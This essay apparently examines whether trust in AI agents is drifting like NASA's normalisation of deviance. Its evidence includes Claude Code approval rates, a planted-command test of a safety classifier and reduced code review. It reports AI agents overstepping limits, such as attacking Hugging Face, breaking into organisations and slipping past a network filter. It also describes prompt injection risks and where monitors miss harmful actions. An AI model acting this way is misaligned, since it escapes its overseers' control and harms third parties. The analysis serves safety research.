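He found that NASA had also relaxed its standards for the shuttle's main engines. At first, NASA seems to have required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as it planned to use that type of engine. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the earliest point at which anyone had found a crack. Finally, it counted only blades that broke completely as failures, and by that definition no engine had failed. An airline could improve its agent's record in the same way by counting only the mistakes that customers complain about.

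Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot does not show that the second is safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that Russian roulette players know they may die, whereas NASA's staff believed that each flight was safe. The board is right about what the staff believed, but Feynman is still right that a safe flight is little evidence about the next one if nobody knows why the damage varies.

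### Why people stop checking

Individuals can become less careful even if their organisation's rules stay the same. People respond less to a signal they receive repeatedly without any consequence, which psychologists call habituation. This can happen to an employee who approves refusals made by an airline's AI agent. If one refusal in 500 is wrong and a proper check takes five minutes, the employee will find, on average, one mistake in about 42 hours of checking, and most people would start to skim.

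Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured this effect in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the system caught a constant 87.5 or 56.25 per cent of faults. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. People with the constant system caught about 33 per cent of the faults it missed, while those with the variable system caught about 82 per cent.

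The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. It disappeared when people only had to watch for faults, so their inattention probably came from having other work and a machine that seemed predictable. The tendency to check a machine less when it usually works is called automation complacency. The experiment's percentages don't apply directly to people supervising AI agents. Even the better system in the experiment missed one fault in eight, and many agents make mistakes less often than that, which gives their supervisors even less reason to stay alert.

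A supervisor who notices a mistake must also know how to correct it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine work through which people learn and maintain their skills, but leaves them to take over when something goes wrong. Conditions are then likely to be unusually difficult, and the supervisors may have had no recent practice. This problem may not be obvious at first, because the first supervisors used to do the job themselves. Airline clerks who processed refunds for ten years can tell when the agent has misread a fare rule. Their successors may never have applied the rule, and in a storm they will have to handle the cases that the agent cannot.

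Bainbridge also noted that companies often automate a decision because the machine makes it better or faster than a person can. They then ask a person to check the machine's decisions, which may be impossible.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved several of these problems. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. When the software determined that a crash was imminent, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the safety driver to step in.

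The driver had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Their recordings covered only that trip, so they could not show how her attention had changed over months of driving. The investigators also blamed Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency. Several months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of employees in each test car from two to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage.

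The safety driver in Tempe had the same role as the second O-ring. In both cases, people accepted a weakness in the main system because they believed a backup would make up for it, but they did not make sure that it could. In 1982 NASA officially stopped counting the second O-ring as a reliable backup, yet managers went on citing it as a reason to fly. A company that lets an agent act because "a human approves every step" may be making the same mistake if nobody measures how many bad steps the human stops.

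### When courts presume that the computer is right

The British Post Office kept relying on an accounting system called Horizon even though hundreds of people said it was wrong. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, recorded transactions at local branches from 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office demanded that they repay it, and it prosecuted many of them. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar crimes in cases involving Horizon.

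A change in the law made these cases much harder to defend. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement because it seemed impractical for ordinary machines. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that showed Horizon's faults, and subpostmasters could not inspect the system.

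The Post Office accused Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers argued that Horizon might be at fault and asked for more information about its errors, with little success. In 2010 a jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. A Post Office lawyer then wrote to colleagues that he hoped the verdict would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon.

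The Post Office thus treated convictions as evidence that Horizon was reliable, although the courts had convicted people partly because they presumed it was reliable. Some defendants had pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to reduce their risk of prison, yet their pleas also seemed to confirm that the system worked. As with the safe shuttle flights, each new case made the organisation more confident without testing whether Horizon was reliable.

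In 2019 a High Court judge found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its bugs could cause false shortfalls. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one judgment in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more with a law in 2024.

Horizon was ordinary software, and Fujitsu's engineers could find and explain many of its bugs. In Burrell's terms, the opacity came from secrecy, so the courts could have reduced it by ordering the Post Office to disclose more. Disclosure would help less with an AI agent, so if a court presumed the agent was right, the accused would have almost no way to challenge it.

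### Does the same thing happen with AI agents?

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies were normalising deviance as NASA had. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes passages in which he says that companies treat language models' output as reliable and safe, even though it varies from run to run and an attacker may have influenced it. They let this output trigger actions with serious consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they relax their checks or drop human review altogether. Rehberger says they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

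The comparison with NASA is imperfect because many companies never set a standard for their agents, so they have none to drift from. NASA had a written specification that allowed no erosion, so anyone could later measure how far it had departed from that specification. However, computer security has long had a rule that programs should check input from strangers before acting on it, and companies depart from this rule when they let an agent read any email and then make payments.

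An agent's clean record is in one way weaker evidence than the shuttle's, because attackers look for weak systems, unlike the cold weather that threatened the shuttle's joints. An airline's agent may have gone a year without a successful prompt injection because nobody found it worth attacking when it could issue only €20 vouchers. If the airline then lets it pay refunds of €2,000, attackers have more to gain, so the past year is a poor guide to whether the agent will be safe in the next.

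Competition can make it harder for a company to keep its checks, as schedules and budgets did at NASA. Vaughan notes that NASA always stopped flights to fix problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but did not stop for ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Most worries about an agent are ambiguous in this way. If an airline's staff take two days to review each refund and a rival pays within minutes, a manager can easily calculate how many customers the airline loses because of the delay, but it is harder to calculate what the reviews prevent.

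Default settings matter because most people leave them alone. If an agent asks for permission before each of the 40 tool calls in a rebooking, an employee who supervises 25 rebookings a day will receive 1,000 requests and be very tempted to click "always allow". Once somebody does, the agent stops asking, and the next employee may not know that it ever asked. Vaughan describes something similar in organisations, where people who join after a practice has become normal may accept it without question, or object at first and then give in when colleagues tell them that this is how things are done.

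Organisations can also come to depend on a system or its supplier so heavily that they can no longer question it. NASA's senior managers relied on the project teams for information about the O-rings, so they mostly approved what the teams had already decided, in a review they intended as an independent check. NASA's internal safety staff depended for funding on the organisation they were checking, and could not run their own tests. An airline that rents an agent may likewise have little evidence about the agent's safety except what the supplier provides. If the airline has also laid off its refund clerks, it may have to keep using the agent even after finding a serious fault.

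Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection until an attack causes harm that makes headlines. NASA's history suggests that even a disaster may not change an organisation for long. After Challenger, NASA replaced managers, rewrote procedures and promised to put safety before the schedule. Budget cuts and new deadlines undid many of the improvements, and Columbia broke apart 17 years after Challenger. Vaughan reports that many people at NASA believed the agency had changed so much that the two accidents had nothing in common.

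### Telling normalisation from learning

People who defend relaxing checks can argue that this is how anyone learns from experience. An airline supervises a new clerk closely for a month, then less closely if the clerk does well. Checking every decision for twenty years would waste money that the airline could spend on more serious risks. On this view, people call ordinary learning "normalisation of deviance" only after it has turned out badly.

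This objection is partly right, since a good record can be a sound reason to check less. But people can tell whether they have learned something or normalised a problem before anything goes wrong. They have learned something if they investigated the original worry and resolved it, and normalised the problem if they relaxed the standard only because nothing had gone wrong.

NASA has fixed some safety problems and left others unresolved. When it found faulty wiring and cracked balls in the ball strut tie rod assembly, it stopped launches, sometimes for months, and corrected the problems. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had repeatedly "addressed" the O-ring and foam problems in its reviews but never fully resolved them. When turbine blades cracked, NASA changed its definition of failure, which was not a good reason to worry less. But engineers also changed the shape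 of the blades, treated their surface and insulated them, and the new blades had not cracked by the time Feynman wrote his report. If that result held up, NASA would have had a good reason to stop worrying.

Investigating a problem does not guarantee understanding it. Thiokol and NASA studied the O-rings for years, with calculations, laboratory tests and long presentations, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the engineers understood what was happening and never understood why. One sign of this was their failed prediction that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. When they found 0.171 inches in a nozzle joint, they blamed a leak test that had failed to reveal a bad seal, raised the pressure of that test, and kept flying. After a joint between two booster segments failed and destroyed Challenger, Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission investigating the accident,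 suggested to Mulloy that the error in the nozzle joint analysis should at least have made him suspect the similar analysis for the segment joints.

An airline can apply the test without fully understanding its agent's model. Suppose the airline originally worried that the agent would often charge the wrong baggage fee. Staff check 3,000 varied bookings and find two small mistakes. The airline has now measured how often the agent makes this common kind of mistake, so it can reasonably check fewer fees.

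Suppose instead that the worry was about hidden instructions in customers' documents. A year of successful ordinary refunds would not resolve it, because ordinary customers don't attach hidden instructions. *AI security policy*, a working draft from July 2026 (ekr, 2026), states that nobody yet knows how to secure AI agents completely. The airline can't claim to have removed the danger, but it could limit the damage with code that caps refunds and sends them only to the account that paid. It could then justify relaxing its review of small refunds without relying on the luck of not being attacked.

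The airline also has to make sure that its good record doesn't come from checking less closely. Suppose the agent mishandles 1 per cent of 10,000 monthly requests. While staff check every request carefully, they find 100 mistakes a month. If they later check only one request in ten, they will find about ten. If they also become less attentive and catch only a third of the mistakes in the requests they check, they will find about three. A manager who looks only at the number of mistakes found will see a fall of 97 per cent and may cut the checks again, although the agent is as unreliable as it was at the start.

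## Is unexplained action by AI agents becoming routine?

Unexplained action by AI agents is already routine among programmers. Many let an agent run commands on their computers without reading the commands first, and at least one software company leaves almost a third of its proposed code changes without human review. This could be normalisation of deviance or a sensible response to good results. Which one it is depends on whether people relaxed their checks because they had resolved the concern that prompted them, or only because nothing had gone wrong.

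### How much users let an agent do alone

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, by default it asked permission before running a command or changing a file. Users could turn on automatic approval, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that they did so more often as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

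Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, but with experience they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is a reasonable way to supervise work that is easy to undo, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching for danger. People interrupted most often to supply missing context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted the wrong files.

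Experience may not explain why these users were more trusting. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have trusted it more from the start. They may also have given it harder tasks, which would need more interruptions.

Use of the agent by Anthropic's own staff provides better evidence of justified trust. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People have good reason to intervene less if the agent fails less, although Claude, the model behind the agent, rated the tasks' difficulty and success.

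Agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models seem to get more supervision. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude made these ratings too, and it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true level is probably lower.

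### Do people read what they approve?

By August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the permission checks.

A 97 per cent approval rate does not in itself show carelessness. If 999 commands in 1,000 are harmless, a user who catches every harmful one will still approve 99.9 per cent of commands. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented, so they do not accept everything. But a plan is easier to judge than a line of code, and a user may reject one because they prefer another approach. Neither figure measures how many dangerous commands people would catch.

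Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then checked whether its automated classifier, a program that decides whether to let a command run, would have blocked the same commands.

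The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier stopped 937, or 89 per cent. The published counts also show how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human check to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89 per cent to 89.6 per cent. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. A company that has a tired employee back up an automated check shouldn't count on two independent chances to stop a mistake.

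The testers also got worse as they went on, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits the older experiments on automation complacency, though some of the fall may be because the testers who got through 50 prompts were people who approve things quickly.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6 per cent figure to programmers in general. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted, and people paid to complete a task may want to finish it quickly. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment provides little evidence about differences between individuals. Anthropic was also testing its own product and benefits if customers let agents run for longer. On the other hand, people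 who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to notice than a subtle one.

Even if the true figure is several times higher, most users were not checking the commands, which was the purpose of the prompts. This is a case of normalisation, in which users stopped reading the commands because approving them had never caused trouble, although nobody had shown that they were safe enough to go unread. The design is mostly to blame, because few people could carefully make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

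### Replacing the person with a classifier

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this "auto mode", the agent no longer asks before each command. The classifier blocks commands that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems outside the user's project, and the agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

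Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an early version decided which of the agent's commands to block. The classifier, itself a language model, read the user's messages and the agent's commands. It did not read the results that tools returned, or the agent's explanations, which might have persuaded it to allow something dangerous. A quick first stage answered only yes or no and erred towards blocking. If it flagged a command, a second stage reasoned about the case before making the final decision.

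The second stage made auto mode bearable to use, but it also let more bad actions through. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked only 0.4 per cent. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share of bad actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

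In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each fix outweighed its benefits.

Whether auto mode makes users safer depends on what they did before. It helps a great deal if they had switched off all the checks or approved every prompt without reading it. Anthropic admits that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who reviewed each command carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to working systems.

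Records from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects.

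Auto mode could also encourage people to give agents more to do. In the experiment, 86 per cent of dangerous commands got past the testers and 11 per cent got past the classifier, so the classifier's advantage would disappear if agents attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands as before. Nothing suggests an increase that large. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 per cent more code changes. But a user who leaves an agent running overnight gives up the chance to notice a problem that the classifier was not built to catch.

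The change therefore improves safety for most users but adds a second opaque system, the classifier. The agent receives a reason when the classifier blocks a command, though it may not be the real one, and the user normally sees nothing when a command is allowed. This makes the agent's actions harder to understand, but the loss is smaller than it seems, because people who approve commands without reading them don't understand what the agent is doing either.

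For programming, reliance on the classifier is closer to justified trust than to normalisation. Anthropic measured the failure rates of the old check and the classifier on the same commands, and published some of the classifier's failures. Independent researchers should repeat the comparison using real projects and subtler dangers.

The published results concern only Claude Code, so the case is undecided elsewhere. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, whose users include many people who do not write code. Programmers can run a program to see whether it works and can usually restore an earlier version. A lawyer or an airline clerk may find the agent's mistakes much harder to notice, and can't take back an email to a customer.

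### When code outgrows its reviewers

Code review has traditionally been a second safeguard for programmers. A developer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this practice at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

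The company reached that point in ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, because more people were also writing code. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent, and the share that a human approved without comment stayed at about half.

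Human reviewers commented on more pull requests at the end of the period than at the start, but the number with no human review grew about ninefold. For every 1,000 pull requests at the start, about 390 received a written comment from a human reviewer and 110 had no human review. By the end, those 1,000 had grown to about 3,100, of which about 650 received a comment and 990 had no human review.

He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had suffered and found none. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Reviewers also wrote about 9 per cent more comments on AI-written pull requests than on others of similar size by the same author, which suggests that people engaged with the ones they reviewed.

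The researchers acknowledge that these measures are coarse. They would miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain after a year. A change is also reversed only if someone notices a fault, and fewer people were looking for faults. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller gains in output and less pressure on reviewers.

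Evidence from open-source software, whose code anyone can read, is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the completed pull requests people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, though some projects may have had nobody else to ask. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones. Projects completed the agents' pull requests faster than human ones, perhaps because the agents were doing smaller jobs.

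Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined 2,135 code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Human reviewers looked at about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was slightly lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. The rate was lowest, at under 30 per cent, for 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of pull requests.

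The number of human comments per 1,000 lines fell much further. By June 2026, it was 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for code with signs of AI use and 46 per cent for other code. This may overstate the loss of attention. If a pull request doubles in length and the reviewer still makes three comments, the rate halves even though the reviewer has worked just as hard. Many lines of AI-written code may also be routine. But a reviewer who spends the same time on twice as much code has less time for each line.

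The evidence on organisations is inconclusive but leans towards normalisation. The company in He and colleagues' study had good results, but it set a target only for output, not for how much code people should review or understand. Its measure of success included the extra pull requests but not the ninefold growth in unreviewed ones. Managers could still justify the reduction in review, for example by having experts compare the faults in a random sample of unreviewed changes with those in reviewed ones.

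### AI systems that check other AI systems

Automated review also raises the question of how anyone knows that the reviewer works. More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff took part in an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. Their joint report warned that AI developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, even in safety tests, so the developers' staff may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. The report added that nobody has confirmed that the overseeing systems share their developers' aims.

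Bodkin and colleagues collected similar accounts from staff at these companies. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues are quickly coming to depend on models even to see what is going on. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said there was no real choice but to have one copy of the model read another's output, and that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. These are a few people's impressions, and they may not be typical, because striking remarks are more likely to be repeated.

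Anthropic's figures suggest that the experience is common, though. The company estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026. In such work, the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding how the model did the work.

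An AI reviewer can still be very useful, because it does not get bored and can read every line of 3,100 pull requests. But it may make the same mistakes as the AI system that wrote the code. Suppose an agent introduces 100 faults and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of those it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, it misses 20. If 30 of them come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, it catches 56 and misses 44. A company that had tested the reviewer only on faults it can recognise would still expect it to miss 20.

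A company may buy an AI agent and its AI reviewer from the same developer, so the two may share misunderstandings. METR faced this problem when it relied on agents to analyse the Hugging Face attack, because some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. Human reviewers can share misunderstandings too, but a company can choose people with different backgrounds.

Trust in AI oversight is justified where someone has measured it against known answers, as Anthropic did with the planted commands. It is not yet clear whether trust is justified for most of what these systems now do inside AI companies. Testers can plant dangerous commands or ordinary bugs and check whether a reviewer finds them. They can't check a reviewer's judgment in the same way when the question is whether a new training method will make a model less honest two months later, because nobody knows the answer in advance.

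### What developers tell their customers

An airline could partly make up for its own ignorance about an agent it buys if the developer published good safety evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer and colleagues, examines how much developers disclose about 30 prominent agents. It records 45 pieces of information about each, such as who makes it, what it can do without approval and how the developer has tested it. The researchers used public documents and gave developers a chance to comment, but did not combine the results into a score.

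They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Testing the underlying model alone is a poor substitute. Some developers may have run tests and kept the results private, but customers cannot rely on results they have not seen.

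*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, rates companies that develop large AI models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each piece of information that a company discloses adequately. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition added new companies and changed some of the indicators. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

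A high score does not mean that a model is safe or that anyone can explain its decisions. A company could earn points by describing its training data and computing power in detail without knowing why its model refuses a refund. But outsiders need these details to check a developer's claims, and companies were least open about them and about the effects of their models after release.

OpenAI and Anthropic now report how much of their research AI systems carry out and how often people have to intervene. According to Bodkin and colleagues, none of these figures measures whether staff understand what the systems produce, and neither company has said what level would make it slow down.

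Customers who deploy agents on these terms haven't seen the evidence that would justify trusting them. Their acceptance is better described as normalisation than as justified trust, though the term fits loosely because agent developers never had a settled standard of disclosure to depart from. Customers have become used to buying agents without seeing the test results, and every purchase gives developers less reason to publish them.

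### A dropped pledge and several pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to adopt as its models become more capable. Earlier versions pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

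Unlike NASA's managers, who moved in small steps, Anthropic changed its policy openly and all at once. A serious argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But nobody had resolved the worry behind the pledge, that a model might become more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The exception also applies when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to hurry.

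Later that year, two AI companies did pause some of their training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it recounted in *Path to Astra* (2026). After finding that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

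In September, OpenAI went further and announced a broad pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got past a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

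The best evidence against normalisation is that OpenAI shelved the release because of its own test results, before any customer was harmed. A company that had come to accept such behaviour could have called it a known limitation and released the model with a warning.

The pauses are weaker evidence, because they followed incidents that nobody could overlook. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. NASA also stopped flights when a danger was obvious. The companies decided for themselves when to pause, and OpenAI also left itself to judge when to resume training, saying it would do so once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

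The evidence about developers therefore doesn't settle whether unexplained action is becoming routine. A pause resolves a problem only if the company uses the time to find out what went wrong and fix it. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and the agent got past the network filter on 20 September, though not necessarily in the same run.

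## What should be shown before an agent is deployed, and how can that standard be held?

How much evidence a company should show before it deploys an agent depends on how much harm the agent could do before anyone stopped it. A coding assistant needs the least evidence, provided somebody really reviews its work. A refund agent with a spending limit needs more, but an airline could produce that evidence today. For an agent that changes live systems with nobody watching, a company probably can't yet produce the necessary evidence. Keeping to any of these standards for years is a separate problem, and most proposed remedies have little evidence behind them.

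### Requirements that rise with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent should have to be more reliable the less people check its work. An inconsistent agent is only annoying if a person approves each suggestion, but an unattended agent's mistakes take effect at once. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant and still be unfit to work alone. They suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety for an agent to reach before it leaves its isolated test environment.

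In March 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues gave the US government similar advice in *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), adding that companies should repeat the tests regularly and be able to undo what an unattended agent does. Their only figure is the group's 99.9 to 99.999 per cent for autonomous work in critical fields. By the rule of three, showing this would take between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure. For other uses, they say only that a chatbot that handles money needs higher scores than an internal research assistant.

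The weak point of this proposal is its reliance on human reviewers. It sets a lower standard for reviewed agents because a person is expected to catch their mistakes, but the professional testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven. An agent whose reviewers miss that much is nearly unattended, so a company should have to measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes as well as how well its agent performs. A separate difficulty, which Rabanser and colleagues raise themselves, is that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its users do not want.

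The May 2026 meeting on AI safety in Singapore also produced a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under "validated deployment", a company sets criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent, and makes them stricter for agents with more autonomy, wider abilities or more sensitive work. Two other principles are auditability and legibility, and legibility also includes having the software point out important decisions as they happen. For human oversight, the report recommends that people make decisions at a few chosen points, such as before an irreversible action, because nobody can approve every step of a long task.

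These principles cover more ground than the Princeton group's metrics, but they set no required levels of performance. An airline could adopt all of them and still launch its agent after a weak test. The companion report also advises companies to relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability. That makes sense if the agent's record addresses the risk that led the company to require approvals. But a year of ordinary refunds doesn't show that an agent can resist hidden instructions, and a company that relaxed approvals on that basis would be drifting as NASA did. The principles also leave out agents that work as designed but pursue misaligned goals.

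### Should some agents not be built at all?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face (2025) rank systems by how much control the model has over the program around it. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses tools, then decides when to continue a task. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond any limits that people set in advance. They argue that the risks to people grow as they give up control, and that full autonomy is not worth its risks. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People averted a disaster by checking other warning systems.

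The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 supports part of this argument, because OpenAI had meant to confine the agents that carried it out. Some engineers have similar doubts about using agents in high-risk industries. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) cites a technical report by two international standards bodies, which suggests that highly autonomous systems probably belong in a category whose risks current methods cannot reduce enough.

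A ban on fully autonomous agents would be hard to define. Coding agents write and run their own code every day, mostly within some limits. If any limit makes an agent less than fully autonomous, the ban would affect almost no product. If agents with limits still count as fully autonomous, it would cover tools that programmers already rely on. Competition would also make a ban hard to maintain. The blogger thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that people will remove the human from the loop as soon as the human stops contributing, and that companies will face intense pressure to give up such restrictions.

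A ban on particular permissions would be easier to enforce than a ban on fully autonomous agents. An auditor can check whether code prevents an airline's agent from deleting backups, but would struggle to determine whether the agent is "fully" autonomous. Banning permissions would also achieve most of what Mitchell and colleagues want, since a person keeps some control over the outcome if the agent cannot take an irreversible action alone.

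### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), explain that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but they think the versions proposed by AI alignment researchers have significant limitations. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal does not cover companies that build products on those models, so an airline that built a refund agent on one would have to write its own case.

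Suppose the airline wants to show that the agent can safely decide refunds of up to €100 on its own. The agent receives 2,000 requests and pays out about €50,000 on a normal day. The airline first has to define "safe enough". It might accept wrong payments of up to €2,000 on an average day and €75,000 on the worst day, and require that any customer the agent wrongly refuses can get her money within a week. The main claim should also name the model version and the refund policy, because the argument applies only to those.

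The airline can then claim that code limits its losses whatever the model does. The payment tool rejects any refund above €100, any second refund on the same booking, and any refund to an account other than the one that paid for the ticket. It stops paying when the day's refunds reach €75,000. Engineers can read and test this code like any other program, so the evidence for this claim can be strong.

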